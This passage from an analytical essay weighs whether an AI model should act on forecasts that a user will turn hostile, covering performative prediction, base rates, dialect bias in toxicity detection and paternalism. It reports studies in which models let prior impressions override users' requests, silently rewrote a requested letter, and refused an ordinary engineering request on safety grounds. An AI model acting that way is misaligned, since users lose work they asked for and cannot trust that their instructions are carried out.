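In Snyder and Swann's experiment, the players knew what they expected. Chen and Bargh (1997), in *Nonconscious Behavioral Confirmation Processes*, reported a similar effect without conscious expectation. They subliminally activated a stereotype of African Americans in some participants. Outside judges rated these participants' partners as more hostile than partners in a control group, and the participants also rated their own partners as more hostile.

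This study belongs to research on social priming, the idea that subtle cues can change how people behave, and that research has replicated poorly since. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, reviewed 70 close replications of such experiments. Of the 18 whose teams included one of the original researchers, 12 found a significant effect in the original direction. None of the other 52 found one, and their average effect was practically zero. McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues (2021), in *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, tested whether a hostile cue makes people judge someone else as more hostile, and did not find the effect. The original study had reported a difference of about three points on a ten-point scale.

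One of the failed replications supports behavioural confirmation. Bargh, Chen and a colleague had reported in 1996 that people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), Doyen and colleagues found this effect only when the experimenters expected people to slow down. The experimenters' expectations seem to have changed how the participants walked. The effect was even stronger on the times the experimenters took with a stopwatch, so they may also have seen what they expected.

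The doubts about priming make Chen and Bargh's result weak evidence, but they matter less for an assistant because it acts on an explicit numerical forecast. That is more like reading a questionnaire than seeing a subliminal cue.

### Small effects and many false alarms

Outside the laboratory, such effects seem to be mostly small. Jussim's *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality* (2015) concludes that self-fulfilling prophecies are real and occasionally powerful, but on average "weak, fragile, and fleeting". Jussim argues that people's expectations of each other usually match reality because they were accurate to begin with. Teachers' expectations are the best-studied case. *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005) reviews 35 years of research and finds that they do affect pupils, but that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade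 than to build up.

This is a good reason not to expect a guarded reply to enrage most users. But Jussim's argument relies on people's expectations being fairly accurate, and forecasts of a rare event mostly aren't. The earlier estimate was about 45 false alarms for every correct trigger at a base rate of 1%. If a guarded reply provoked only one in 20 of the users who would have stayed civil, the false alarms would create about two hostile conversations for each one the assistant could have prevented. The forecaster's precision would also rise from about 2% to 7%, even though it was no better at predicting hostility.

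An average can also hide larger effects on some people. Jussim and Harber note that powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among pupils from stigmatised groups. Similarly, Snyder and Swann cite the sociologist Erving Goffman in describing how former prisoners and psychiatric patients may react angrily to prejudice, and how other people may then take that anger as proof that they are dangerous. If a forecaster overestimates the risk from the way some group writes, members of that group would repeatedly meet the guarded tone.

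### Does an assistant hold on to a first impression?

Expecting hostility can bring it about only if the assistant's impression of the user changes its replies, and it does more damage if the impression lasts. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested for both effects, but with impressions of what a user wants rather than of hostility. Six models each held ten-round conversations with a simulated executive who had removed an employee called Alex. The executive defended the decision throughout in some versions, wavered over it in others, and came to regret it in others. The executive then asked for a message that contradicted the conversation so far, such as an offer to take Alex back.

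Without the earlier conversation, the five models that Yang could test wrote the requested message in all 130 runs. When it was included, they did so in anywhere from 45 out of 45 runs for GPT-5.5 to 4 out of 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually asked the user to explain or reconsider first. Of the messages the models did write, 36% contained changes the user hadn't asked for. Yang calls this relational schema lock-in, meaning that the assistant lets its accumulated picture of a user override the user's current request.

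A model's impression of a user can persist after the user changes their mind. This is only indirect evidence about hostility. The models had ten rounds of conversation to draw on, the user gave no reason for the reversal, and checking before an important staffing decision may be sensible. An impression of hostility could rest on one sharp remark, and a friendly next message would be direct evidence against it.

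Forecasters withdraw some of their false alarms when a conversation becomes calmer. But a guarded reply that the assistant has already sent stays in the conversation and may influence the next reply. Soligo and colleagues' retrained model often continued a distressed tone that the researchers had started for it, and a defensive tone might persist in the same way.

If an assistant remembers users between conversations, its impression of someone could last much longer. A saved note that a person "gets aggressive" could make the assistant guarded weeks later, when that person is in a good mood. Yang didn't test this kind of memory, but did collect public complaints that point to the risk. An engineering student reported that an assistant refused, on safety grounds, to help choose electrical parts for an aerospace project. When the student signed out and asked again, it gave detailed help. It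 is unclear whether the account's history caused the refusal.

Yang also studied how people react by having 360 participants ask an assistant with scripted replies for a letter cancelling an investment. When it simply wrote the letter, they rated how much it questioned their decision at 2.5 out of 7 on average, and 88% sent the letter. When it openly challenged the decision or asked whether they wanted its opinion, the average ratings were between 4 and 5, and 47–61% sent a letter. When it instead wrote a letter suspending the investment without telling them, the average rating was 2.6, about the same as when it complied, and 75% sent the altered letter.

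Users may therefore notice an open correction but miss a silent change, which would leave them nothing to resent. However, Yang didn't measure anger, and results from changing a letter may not apply to changing a tone.

None of these experiments told a model that its user was hostile, and none tested the whole chain from expectation to hostility with an assistant and real users. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from interactions between people. Researchers could easily test whether expecting hostility changes a model's replies by giving it the same civil messages with and without a note that the user often becomes abusive, and asking raters to compare the replies.

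### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Machine learning researchers study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", meaning prediction that influences its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts they might default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

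Developers normally train a model to make the smallest possible error on a fixed set of records. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the records depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people act on its predictions. They then define the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average error of model θ on cases drawn from D(θ)

Changing the model's parameters, θ, changes both its predictions and the cases it has to predict, so a model that did well on old records may do badly on cases that its predictions have influenced.

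They illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. The same calculation works for conversations, here with invented numbers. Suppose 60% of tense conversations turn hostile when the assistant behaves normally. A forecast above 50% makes it guarded, and every ten points above 50% add three points to the share that turn hostile:

actual rate = 60% + 0.3 × (forecast − 50%)

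A forecaster trained on the old conversations predicts that 60% of conversations will turn hostile. Once the assistant acts on this forecast, 63% turn hostile. Retraining on the new records raises the forecast to 63%, which raises the actual rate to 63.9%. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the actual rate both settle at about 64.3%.

Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Its forecasts exactly match what happens, but the assistant's own behaviour accounts for 4.3 of the 64.3 points. Someone who looked only at the latest records could not detect that contribution.

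Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk makes this worse. Suppose relaxed conversations mirror the tense ones, so that 40% normally turn hostile and a low forecast reduces that rate by making the assistant warmer. The lowest average squared error then comes from predicting a 75% chance of hostility for tense conversations, of which 67.5% turn hostile. This forecast is further from the actual rate than the stable forecast is, but it pushes the rate further from 50%, which makes individual conversations easier to predict.

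In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, however strongly they influence events. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had thought that the influence of published forecasts made economic forecasting invalid, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). But Perdomo also shows that accurate forecasts are often undesirable, so an assistant's developer can't treat a forecast's accuracy as proof that the assistant should act on it.

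### How a harmful forecaster can look accurate

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of the side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict who will live longest and treats only them. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The hospital therefore withholds treatment from the people it would have helped, who die even sooner as a result, and the model still looks accurate.

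The same thing can happen with steering. Suppose an assistant holds 1,000 conversations, 100 of them contain a tense moment, and the forecaster triggers in exactly those 100. The table compares three invented outcomes. AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that the forecaster scores a random hostile conversation higher than a random civil one, with ties counting as half.

| | No steering | Steering that irritates | Steering that works |
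|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, of 100 tense conversations | 20 | 30 | 5 |
| Hostile, of 900 other conversations | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Precision | 20% | 30% | 5% |
| Recall | 69% | 77% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 8.2% | 7.3% | 9.6% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

The forecaster scores better on every measure when the irritating assistant causes ten extra hostile conversations, and worse on every measure when the effective assistant prevents 15.

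Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this for a simple case with one yes-or-no warning sign and a fixed threshold. If the predicted outcome is bad, nobody acted on the sign before, and the mix of cases stays the same, then a rise in AUC means that acting on the forecast did harm, and a fall means it helped. They consider harm less likely in medicine when doctors treat high-risk patients, because most treatments must first be shown to help in trials. A company can give its assistant a guarded tone without such a trial.

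Checking the probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the conversations to which it gives a 20% risk turn hostile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after people start using it, acting on its forecasts has made no difference to the outcomes it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues' stable model doesn't contradict this, because it matches only the records from after the assistant began to act. Even when a model is well calibrated both before and after, the assistant's actions may have affected individuals, since they could calm ten users and anger ten others without changing the total.

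### When success looks like failure

A forecast can also be self-defeating, turning out wrong because someone acted on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that traffic predictions can work this way, because drivers may avoid a road where they expect a jam. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness is often to prevent it, and that acting on the prediction can make the model's measured performance worse.

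The immediate danger for an assistant is that its developer sees precision fall from 20% to 5% and switches off steering that works. Retraining can also switch it off without anyone deciding to. In the new records, complaints such as "did you even read what I sent?" lead to hostility only 5% of the time, because the assistant responded by finding the fault. The retrained forecaster therefore rates such complaints as nearly harmless. If the assistant steers only when the predicted risk is at least 10%, it stops steering, and 20 in 100 tense conversations turn hostile, as they did before, until the next round of retraining brings the warnings back.

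Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining may never settle. In their extreme example, a low forecast always brings about the event and a high one always prevents it, so retraining switches endlessly between the two. Retraining is guaranteed to settle only under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the model has a small enough effect on what people do. A fixed threshold can break this condition. If the threshold is 10%, for example, a forecast that drops from 11% to 9% switches the steering off completely.

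Mixing old records with new ones would make the forecast swing less, but the forecast would then average the risks with and without steering. Recording when the assistant steered doesn't solve this if it steers every tense conversation, because there are no unsteered ones for comparison. The developer can estimate the two risks separately by leaving a random share of tense conversations unsteered.

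## How sure must an assistant be before it acts?

An assistant should act on a forecast when acting is likely to prevent more harm than it causes, so how sure it must be depends on the action. A slight suspicion is enough to justify a softer tone. The assistant should be much surer before telling a user that the conversation is getting tense, because that remark does more harm if the forecast is wrong.

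### Weighing a step

Five quantities decide whether a step is worth taking:

- *p* is the probability that the conversation turns hostile if the assistant carries on as usual.
- *H* is the harm if that happens.
- *c* is the cost of the step itself, such as a less useful answer, whether or not the forecast is right.
- *r* is the share of would-be hostile conversations that the step keeps civil.
- *b* is the share of would-be civil conversations that the step turns hostile.

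If the assistant does nothing, the expected harm is *pH*. If it takes the step, the conversation can still turn hostile, either because the step fails or because it provokes someone who would have stayed civil. The expected harm is then

c + p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)bH

Acting pays when this is less than *pH*, which simplifies to

c + (1 − p)bH < prH

In other words, the cost of the step plus the hostility it provokes must be smaller than the hostility it prevents. Dividing by *H* and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

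p > (c/H + b) / (r + b)

Nobody has measured *r* or *b* for an assistant, so the values below are invented.

| Step | c/H | b | r | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softening the tone | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 6.5% |
| Naming the tension | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 40% |

Naming the tension prevents hostility in 40% of cases here, compared with 30%, but its drawbacks are ten times as great and it provokes ten times as many people. An assistant that used one threshold for every step would therefore take some steps too often or others too rarely.

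A step that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but not necessarily the best option. At a risk of 50%, both steps pass, but softening the tone reduces the expected harm by 13.5% of *H*, while naming the tension reduces it by only 5% of *H*. If the assistant can take only one step, naming the tension is better only when the risk is above about 95%.

The result is very sensitive to *b*. If a softer tone turned 5% of civil users hostile instead of 1%, the threshold for using it would rise from 6.5% to 17%. The research on self-fulfilling expectations gives reason to worry about such effects, but it doesn't provide a figure for the formula.

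Rereading the user's first message before a fourth attempt at the script provokes nobody and usually improves the answer, so its threshold is zero or below. But if *c/H* is as large as *r*, a step isn't worth taking even when hostility is certain. This could be true of ending the conversation, because losing the assistant's help may be worse for the user than a few insults aimed at software.

### What the base rate does

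The rule depends on the real probability of hostility, which a forecaster trained on balanced data doesn't provide. The table covers 1,000 conversations at three base rates, using the recall (76.1%) and false positive rate (34.2%) of Gemma 2, the best model that Tran and colleagues tested.

| Conversations that derail | Correct triggers | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 381 | 171 | 69% |
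| 5% | 38 | 325 | 10% |
| 1% | 8 | 339 | 2% |

Precision is the average risk in the conversations where the system triggers, so it is directly comparable to the thresholds above. At a base rate of 5%, softening the tone at every trigger would do slightly more good than harm, but naming the tension would do far more harm than good. At a base rate of 1%, both would do more harm than good, and hostility towards assistants seems to be rarer than that.

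The same correction applies to a single forecast. When Gemma 2 triggered in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, its average score was 0.72. That corresponds to a real risk of about 12% in a setting where 5% of conversations derail, and about 2.5% where 1% do. Working backwards gives the score that the forecaster would have to produce before each step was worthwhile:

| Conversations that derail | Score needed to soften the tone | Score needed to name the tension |
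|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.87 | 0.985 |

A score of 0.985 is a high threshold for a forecaster that is right 71% of the time. Small errors in scores that high greatly change the estimated risk. If 1% of conversations turn hostile, a score of 0.985 means a 40% risk, but a score of 0.95 means only 16%.

These calculations assume that the forecaster makes errors at the same rate in the new setting, which may be too pessimistic. The Reddit test pairs derailed conversations with similar civil ones, so the model has to distinguish heated debates that ended badly from heated debates that didn't. Most conversations with an assistant are about things like recipes and spreadsheets, and a forecaster should rarely flag those by mistake.

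But to reach a precision of 40% at a base rate of 1%, with the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 34% to about 1%. The best method had a false positive rate of 4% on calm GitHub threads, and even that would give a precision of only about 18%.

### How people decide when to act

People raise far fewer false alarms than the model does. Kim and colleagues had nine university students play a forecasting game. The players read a Reddit debate one comment at a time. After each comment, they could reveal the next one or predict that the conversation would go awry. They succeeded if they reached the end of a civil conversation without raising an alarm, or raised one before revealing an attack.

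After a warm-up, each player went through two rounds of ten conversations and found out after each conversation whether they had been right. Both rounds drew from the same 84 conversations, about half of which ended in an attack, but no player saw the same one twice.

In the second round, the players raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with 36.2% for the model on the same sample. But they also missed more attacks, catching 55.6% of them, so their overall accuracy was about 70%, roughly the same as the model's. Practice seems to have helped, since in the first round they raised false alarms in 24.4% of civil conversations and their accuracy was 62.2%.

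The players weren't generally more cautious than the model, which rules out one possible explanation, that people wait for stronger signs of trouble. The researchers found that when players raised an alarm, the model's estimate of the risk averaged 0.61, lower than the 0.72 at which the model itself triggered.

The players were more selective than the model. The model's estimate of the risk fell with the next comment after 61% of its own alarms, but after only 24% of the players'. Such a drop suggests that the tension was already passing. Kim and colleagues conclude that people hold back when they expect a conversation to recover.

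The experiment was small. The 15.6% false-alarm rate works out to 7 of 45 civil conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 29%. The tension estimates also came from the model, since nobody asked the players how tense each moment felt. Even this level of restraint wouldn't make heavier steps worthwhile in ordinary use. With the players' error rates, about 16% of alarms would be correct if 5% of conversations turned hostile, and between 3% and 4% would be correct if 1% did.

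### Waiting for the next message

Kim and colleagues built their deferral method to imitate this restraint. At each tense moment, a second language model, trained on the same forum, simulates ten possible replies. The system waits if more than seven of them are calm enough to bring the forecast back down.

In one debate about whether people unfairly police Leonardo DiCaprio's dating life, a participant asked, "So what is your opinion?" and followed it with a pointed guess. The forecaster alone would have triggered an intervention, but nine of the ten simulated replies were calm, so the system waited. The participant later explained that the question was sincere, and the conversation stayed civil.

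The method also failed in some cases. In a debate about religion, one person told another to answer the argument properly. Nine of the ten simulated replies were again calm and none were sarcastic, but the real reply was sarcastic ("There, that better?"). A moderator later removed a comment for hostility.

The table shows the results on the full Reddit test. The method in the third row is as likely to wait as the deferral method, but it waits at random moments. The method in the fourth row never waits and uses a higher threshold, which the researchers chose using the test answers so that its false positive rate would match that of the deferral method.

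| Method | False positive rate | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 alone | 34.3% | 76.1% | 70.9% |
| With deferral | 26.7% | 68.4% | 70.9% |
| With random deferral | 30.2% | 69.0% | 69.4% |
| With a higher threshold | 26.7% | 66.8% | 70.0% |

Deferral cut false alarms by more than a fifth. Accuracy stayed the same because recall fell by about as much as the false positive rate, and the test contains equal numbers of civil and derailed conversations. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms just as much while catching slightly fewer attacks. The simulations therefore add only 1.6 percentage points of recall over a higher threshold, and they require writing ten messages at every tense moment.

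A developer can adjust how readily the system waits by changing how many of the ten replies must be calm. If two are enough, the false positive rate falls to 16.8% and recall to 51.3%, similar to the human players. If all ten must be calm, the rates are 31.5% and 73.9%. On the Wikipedia collection, waiting barely reduced the false positive rate (from 36.7% to 35.3%), and a higher threshold worked better. Kim and colleagues expected this because that collection leaves out conversations with rude comments before the end, so it contains few recoveries.

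Whether deferral is worthwhile depends on how often conversations derail. On the balanced test, where half of them do, deferral avoids about one false alarm for every attack it misses. If only 5% derail, it avoids about 19 for every attack missed. At that rate, deferral is worthwhile for a step such as naming the tension, where each false alarm does real harm. A false alarm does so little harm when the step is softening the tone that the assistant might as well act at once.

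An assistant in a private chat also can't wait silently, as a system watching a debate can while someone else speaks. A user who has just complained expects a reply, so deferring means sending the one the assistant would have sent anyway. With the broken script, tension is unlikely to pass by itself if that reply contains the same wrong date format. A useful simulation would have to predict how the user would respond to the assistant's planned reply. The method fits group chats better, because the assistant can stay silent there for one more message.

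### What a false alarm costs

In the formula, the penalty for a false alarm is *c* plus the chance of provoking someone. A false alarm can harm the person who receives it in several ways.

The most direct harm from wrongly predicting hostility is worse help. Suppose a user trying to find out why a script crashes writes, "did you even read what I sent?" If the assistant takes this as a sign of coming abuse and becomes guarded, it might shorten its explanation or stop asking questions that could annoy the user. But the user needs a fuller answer than before.

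Acting visibly can also alienate someone who has been civil, as some Wikipedia moderators told Schluger and colleagues in interviews. Repeated mistakes wear away trust. Kim and colleagues list lost trust, overloaded moderators and the disruption of conversations that were recovering among the harms of needless alerts. Most ConvoWizard users had seen warnings they considered wrong.

The least visible harm is that people stop complaining. If the assistant responds to blunt corrections with a lecture or a cooler tone, some users will learn to soften them or keep them to themselves. The assistant then doesn't get the information it needs to fix its mistakes. The company also loses a sign that something is wrong, and its records may contain fewer tense conversations even though the answers are no better.

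Each of these harms may be small, but they add up for frequent users. With a false positive rate of 5%, someone who has 200 civil conversations a year would get about ten false alarms. If that person's writing style doubles the forecaster's false positive rate, they would get about twenty.

### Who gets the false alarms

Programs that detect offensive language have long made more mistakes with some groups than with others. Sap et al. (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. Models trained on widely used collections of labelled tweets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Part of the problem came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they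 were told which dialect it was probably in.

The problem persists in newer tests. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a widely used toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as high, on average, as standard American English. Ghimire attributes much of the harm to the threshold. A seemingly neutral rule such as "act above 0.5" turns a difference in scores into a difference in treatment.

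The pattern varies between dialects and systems. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested filters that block harmful requests to image generators. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% of their African American English versions and 43.8% of their Chicano English versions. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter made the opposite mistake, catching fewer harmful prompts in dialect. These were requests for pictures, so the figures are weak evidence about conversations, but they show that developers can't assume an error will go in the same direction for every group.

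General-purpose language models, which an assistant would use for its forecasts, have a similar bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same intent, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on traits such as rudeness and aggression, and all three gave the African American English versions higher ratings on both. Most differences were small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and larger when they compared two side by side. The side-by-side comparison is more like judging two colleagues in a shared channel than making a forecast in a private chat, which is closer to rating one tweet at a time.

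Simple remedies had mixed results. Telling human annotators which dialect they were reading had made them more lenient, but telling the models didn't reliably help, and it increased the bias of two models in side-by-side comparisons. Training one model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for some traits, but widened it for rudeness and aggression when the model rated tweets separately.

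The bias can also enter through training. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, to teach an assistant which ones people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect. But a less favourable rating doesn't always lead to worse treatment. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that writing in dialect did not by itself lead models to refuse more requests, although stating a Black identity did.

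People writing in a second language may have a similar problem. Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara (2026), in *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese*, compared 145 emails by learners of Japanese with native speakers' rewrites that kept the same meaning. Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the writers from the text alone. All six rated the learners as less approachable, trustworthy and considerate. The models' largest gap was 0.38 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 for Japanese readers, so the models showed less bias than people did. Seeming less considerate is very different from seeming hostile, but a forecaster that responds to missing politeness phrases could easily confuse the two.

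Autistic people often prefer direct, literal language, which others can mistake for rudeness. *NeuroBridge* (Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I don't like your idea at all", which one reader may take as a neutral opinion and another as harsh criticism. It also cites reports of autistic people getting harsh reactions on public forums for comments they meant as factual. In *Social Skills Through an Autistic Lens*, an interviewee called Aria says that non-autistic people "tend to seek out hidden meanings in our words".

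Some autistic people already use assistants to avoid this. One person quoted in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) wanted to write "Look, I contacted you about this 3 times", and had ChatGPT turn it into a polite email. The original is a fair complaint with no insult, and it closely resembles what the user with the broken script wrote. If a forecaster treated it as a warning sign, this person would have to disguise their normal way of writing from the assistant too.

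Telling the assistant about the autism may not solve the problem. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) collected 345,000 pieces of advice from six models. When users said they were autistic, most of the models became less likely to recommend confronting someone. Of the 11 autistic people the researchers interviewed, some found this caution supportive and others found it infantilizing. An assistant with this tendency might talk an autistic user out of emailing the landlord a justified complaint. However, the researchers found little sign that the models associated autistic users with meanness, and they didn't test whether the models would predict hostility from these users.

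None of these studies ran a derailment forecaster on conversations between these users and an assistant, so the size of any difference is unknown. An average can hide such a difference. Suppose a forecaster gives two equally large groups of users a risk of 8%, but hostility follows in 12% of the first group's conversations and 4% of the second's. The forecast is right on average, and it is above the 6.5% at which the decision rule favors softening the tone. Softening the tone therefore helps users overall, but it does the second group more harm than good because their real risk is below the threshold.

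### What a missed case costs

The simplest way to reduce all these problems is to act less often, but then the assistant misses more conversations it could have kept civil. How much that matters depends on who would be hurt. In a private chat, the user may insult the software and leave without a working script. In the shared channel, a colleague may be humiliated in front of the team. With the landlord, the user may lose a deposit that a calmer email could have recovered.

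A larger *H* lowers the threshold, because the cost of the step becomes small by comparison. If the harm in the group chat is five times as large and everything else stays the same, the threshold for naming the tension falls from 40% to 24%. It can't fall below 20%, however serious the harm, because the threshold approaches

b / (r + b)

If an assistant's attempt to prevent hostility provokes some people, it does more damage when hostility is more harmful. High stakes therefore justify acting on a weaker forecast only up to a point. To justify acting on an even weaker forecast, the assistant needs an approach that provokes fewer people or prevents hostility more often.

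Missed cases can also harm the same people as false alarms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) argues that both errors come from judging a message by its wording instead of by what it does. A system that relies on familiar signs of abuse flags harmless messages that contain them, such as one in which a member of a group uses a slur affectionately about the group. It also misses attacks that don't contain them.

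Researchers tested five openly available systems in eleven languages, on harmful messages and harmless ones that looked similar. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling them apart. One system had its highest rates of both missed harmful messages and false alarms in the same language. The tests used hate speech that had already been written, and recognising that should be easier than predicting hostility.

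Raising the threshold for one group is a risky way to correct unequal false alarms. If a forecaster produces too many false alarms for a dialect, a higher threshold for its speakers would spare some of them a needless warning. In a group chat, it would also leave them with less protection when someone writing in the same dialect is about to attack them. A forecaster that can better tell bluntness from hostility in that dialect would reduce both false alarms and missed attacks, but building one requires examples labelled by people who speak the dialect.

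Sabadin and colleagues found that when developers report only a system's false alarms, the language it reads worst can look the most fairly treated. A system that can't read a language may never trigger in it, so it raises no false alarms there but also catches no attacks.

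## When is early steering paternalistic?

Even if the assistant's forecasts were perfect, a user could object that losing their temper is their own business. Philosophers discuss this objection as part of the debate about paternalism, which roughly means interfering with people for their own good.

In the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Gerald Dworkin defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will benefit them or serve their interests.

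Many early steps don't meet the first condition, because they don't interfere with the user's choices. Rereading the user's first message before trying a fourth fix takes nothing away from the user, and neither does a shorter, plainer reply that leaves nothing out. The assistant interferes when it replaces the user's decision with its own. Yang's scripted assistant did this when it wrote a letter suspending an investment that people wanted to cancel. Most of them sent the letter and hardly felt questioned, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a hidden step respects people's choices.

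The second condition explains why ConvoWizard wasn't paternalistic. Its users installed it themselves, knowing that it would comment on their drafts. An assistant could offer a similar setting for anyone who wants to be told when an email sounds angry.

A step that meets all three conditions may still be justified. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), distinguishes soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice isn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. A bystander who has no time to warn him may pull him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If he knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, stopping him for his own sake is hard paternalism, which Feinberg rejects.

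Choices made in anger fall somewhere between voluntary and involuntary. Feinberg counts impulsiveness and clouded judgement among the things that make a choice less voluntary, but he requires a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. A user can't take back a furious email to their landlord, so asking whether they would like to read it again in the morning is a mild form of soft paternalism. An insult typed to an assistant has few consequences for the user, so there is little reason to protect them from it, however angry they are.

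### For whose sake?

When the assistant suggests a break, it may be trying to spare the user a bad evening, protect a colleague, save the company a complaint or spare the model some abuse. Under Dworkin's definition, only the first aim would make the suggestion paternalistic.

| Who benefits | Example | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Toning down the email so that the landlord returns the deposit | The user's consent, or a choice that isn't really voluntary |
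| Another person | Writing privately to one colleague before they attack another | Preventing enough harm to outweigh the burden on the person steered |
| The company | Soothing a customer so that they don't complain | Terms that the customer knows about and can reject |
| The model | Ending a conversation before the insults start | Reason to think that insults can harm the model |

Seana Shiffrin, however, argued in 2000 that paternalism is objectionable because one person puts their own judgement in place of another's on a matter that is the other's to decide. She held that the motive needn't be the other person's welfare. On this view, an assistant that secretly softens the email out of concern for the landlord is also being paternalistic, because the email is the user's. Whichever definition is right, the user can object that the assistant took over a decision they had not handed to it.

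In the broken script example, the user and the company usually both want the script fixed. Their interests diverge when the assistant can't find the fault. A soothing reply may then lower the chance of a complaint or a cancelled subscription without helping the user. A company may reasonably try to keep its customers calm, but it shouldn't present that as care for them.

In the group chat, the main reason to step in is to protect whichever colleague might be attacked. Mill's harm principle allows interference for that reason, but the assistant would be acting against someone who hasn't attacked anyone yet. Wikipedia's rules reserve formal sanctions for people who have committed an offence, and the same limit makes sense for an assistant. It can bring the discussion back to the launch date based on a prediction, but muting someone would punish them for something they may never do.

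The landlord's interests add little to the case for steering. A tenant is entitled to send a harsh private email, even though being called a crook is unpleasant. The landlord's interests would matter more if the email threatened violence.

Early steering is hardest to justify when its purpose is to protect the model. The predicted insult may never come, and if it does, it may not harm the model. Both doubts reduce the expected harm, while the user certainly loses the help they came for.

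### Reading the room

People routinely adjust to each other's moods without asking permission. A waiter who sees a couple arguing doesn't list the specials, and a considerate colleague waits for a better moment to bring bad news. An assistant that greets an exasperated user cheerfully is tactless, and ignoring how the user feels doesn't make it more respectful of their autonomy.

The waiter also acts on a forecast of sorts, so acting on one can't be objectionable in itself. But the couple can see the waiter and guess why he is keeping his distance, while a user can't see that an assistant has reassessed them. The waiter also judges each table separately, whereas a company can set one policy for millions of conversations, with its own interests in mind.

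A second argument for steering is that the assistant can't avoid influencing the user. It has to reply in some tone, and carrying on as before is also a choice with consequences. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend nudges similarly, arguing that a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter, so it might as well put fruit there.

The assistant must have some tone, but this argument doesn't show that the tone must depend on a prediction about the person. The cafeteria puts the fruit in front of everybody, and a developer could likewise have the assistant give every user brief, plain, carefully checked answers. Safewards also changed how staff treated every patient on the ward. The argument supports a good default better than it supports special treatment for users whose conversations are predicted to turn hostile.

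### Good reasons to be angry

The user who writes "did you even read what I sent?" is asking a fair question, because the assistant had overlooked the remark about the dates. If the assistant treats the question mainly as a sign that the conversation may be turning hostile, it may try to calm the user without considering whether the user is right.

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson called this way of treating people the "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage or treat. He contrasts it with ordinary dealings, in which we take someone's resentment as a claim that we have wronged them, and we apologise, explain ourselves or argue back. The objective attitude can be useful, for example when a person is too ill to reason with. But a programmer annoyed by a third failed fix can still reason, and deserves an answer to the complaint.

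Amia Srinivasan's *The Aptness of Anger* (2018) adds that anger can be justified even when it does the angry person no good. If the landlord had no right to keep the deposit, the tenant has reason to be angry, though an angry email may make the landlord less willing to pay. If an assistant talks only about what works, the tenant has lost the money and is also expected to be polite about it. The assistant can instead acknowledge that the landlord seems to be in the wrong, point out that calling the landlord a "crook" could make the money harder to recover, and leave the word in if the tenant still wants it.

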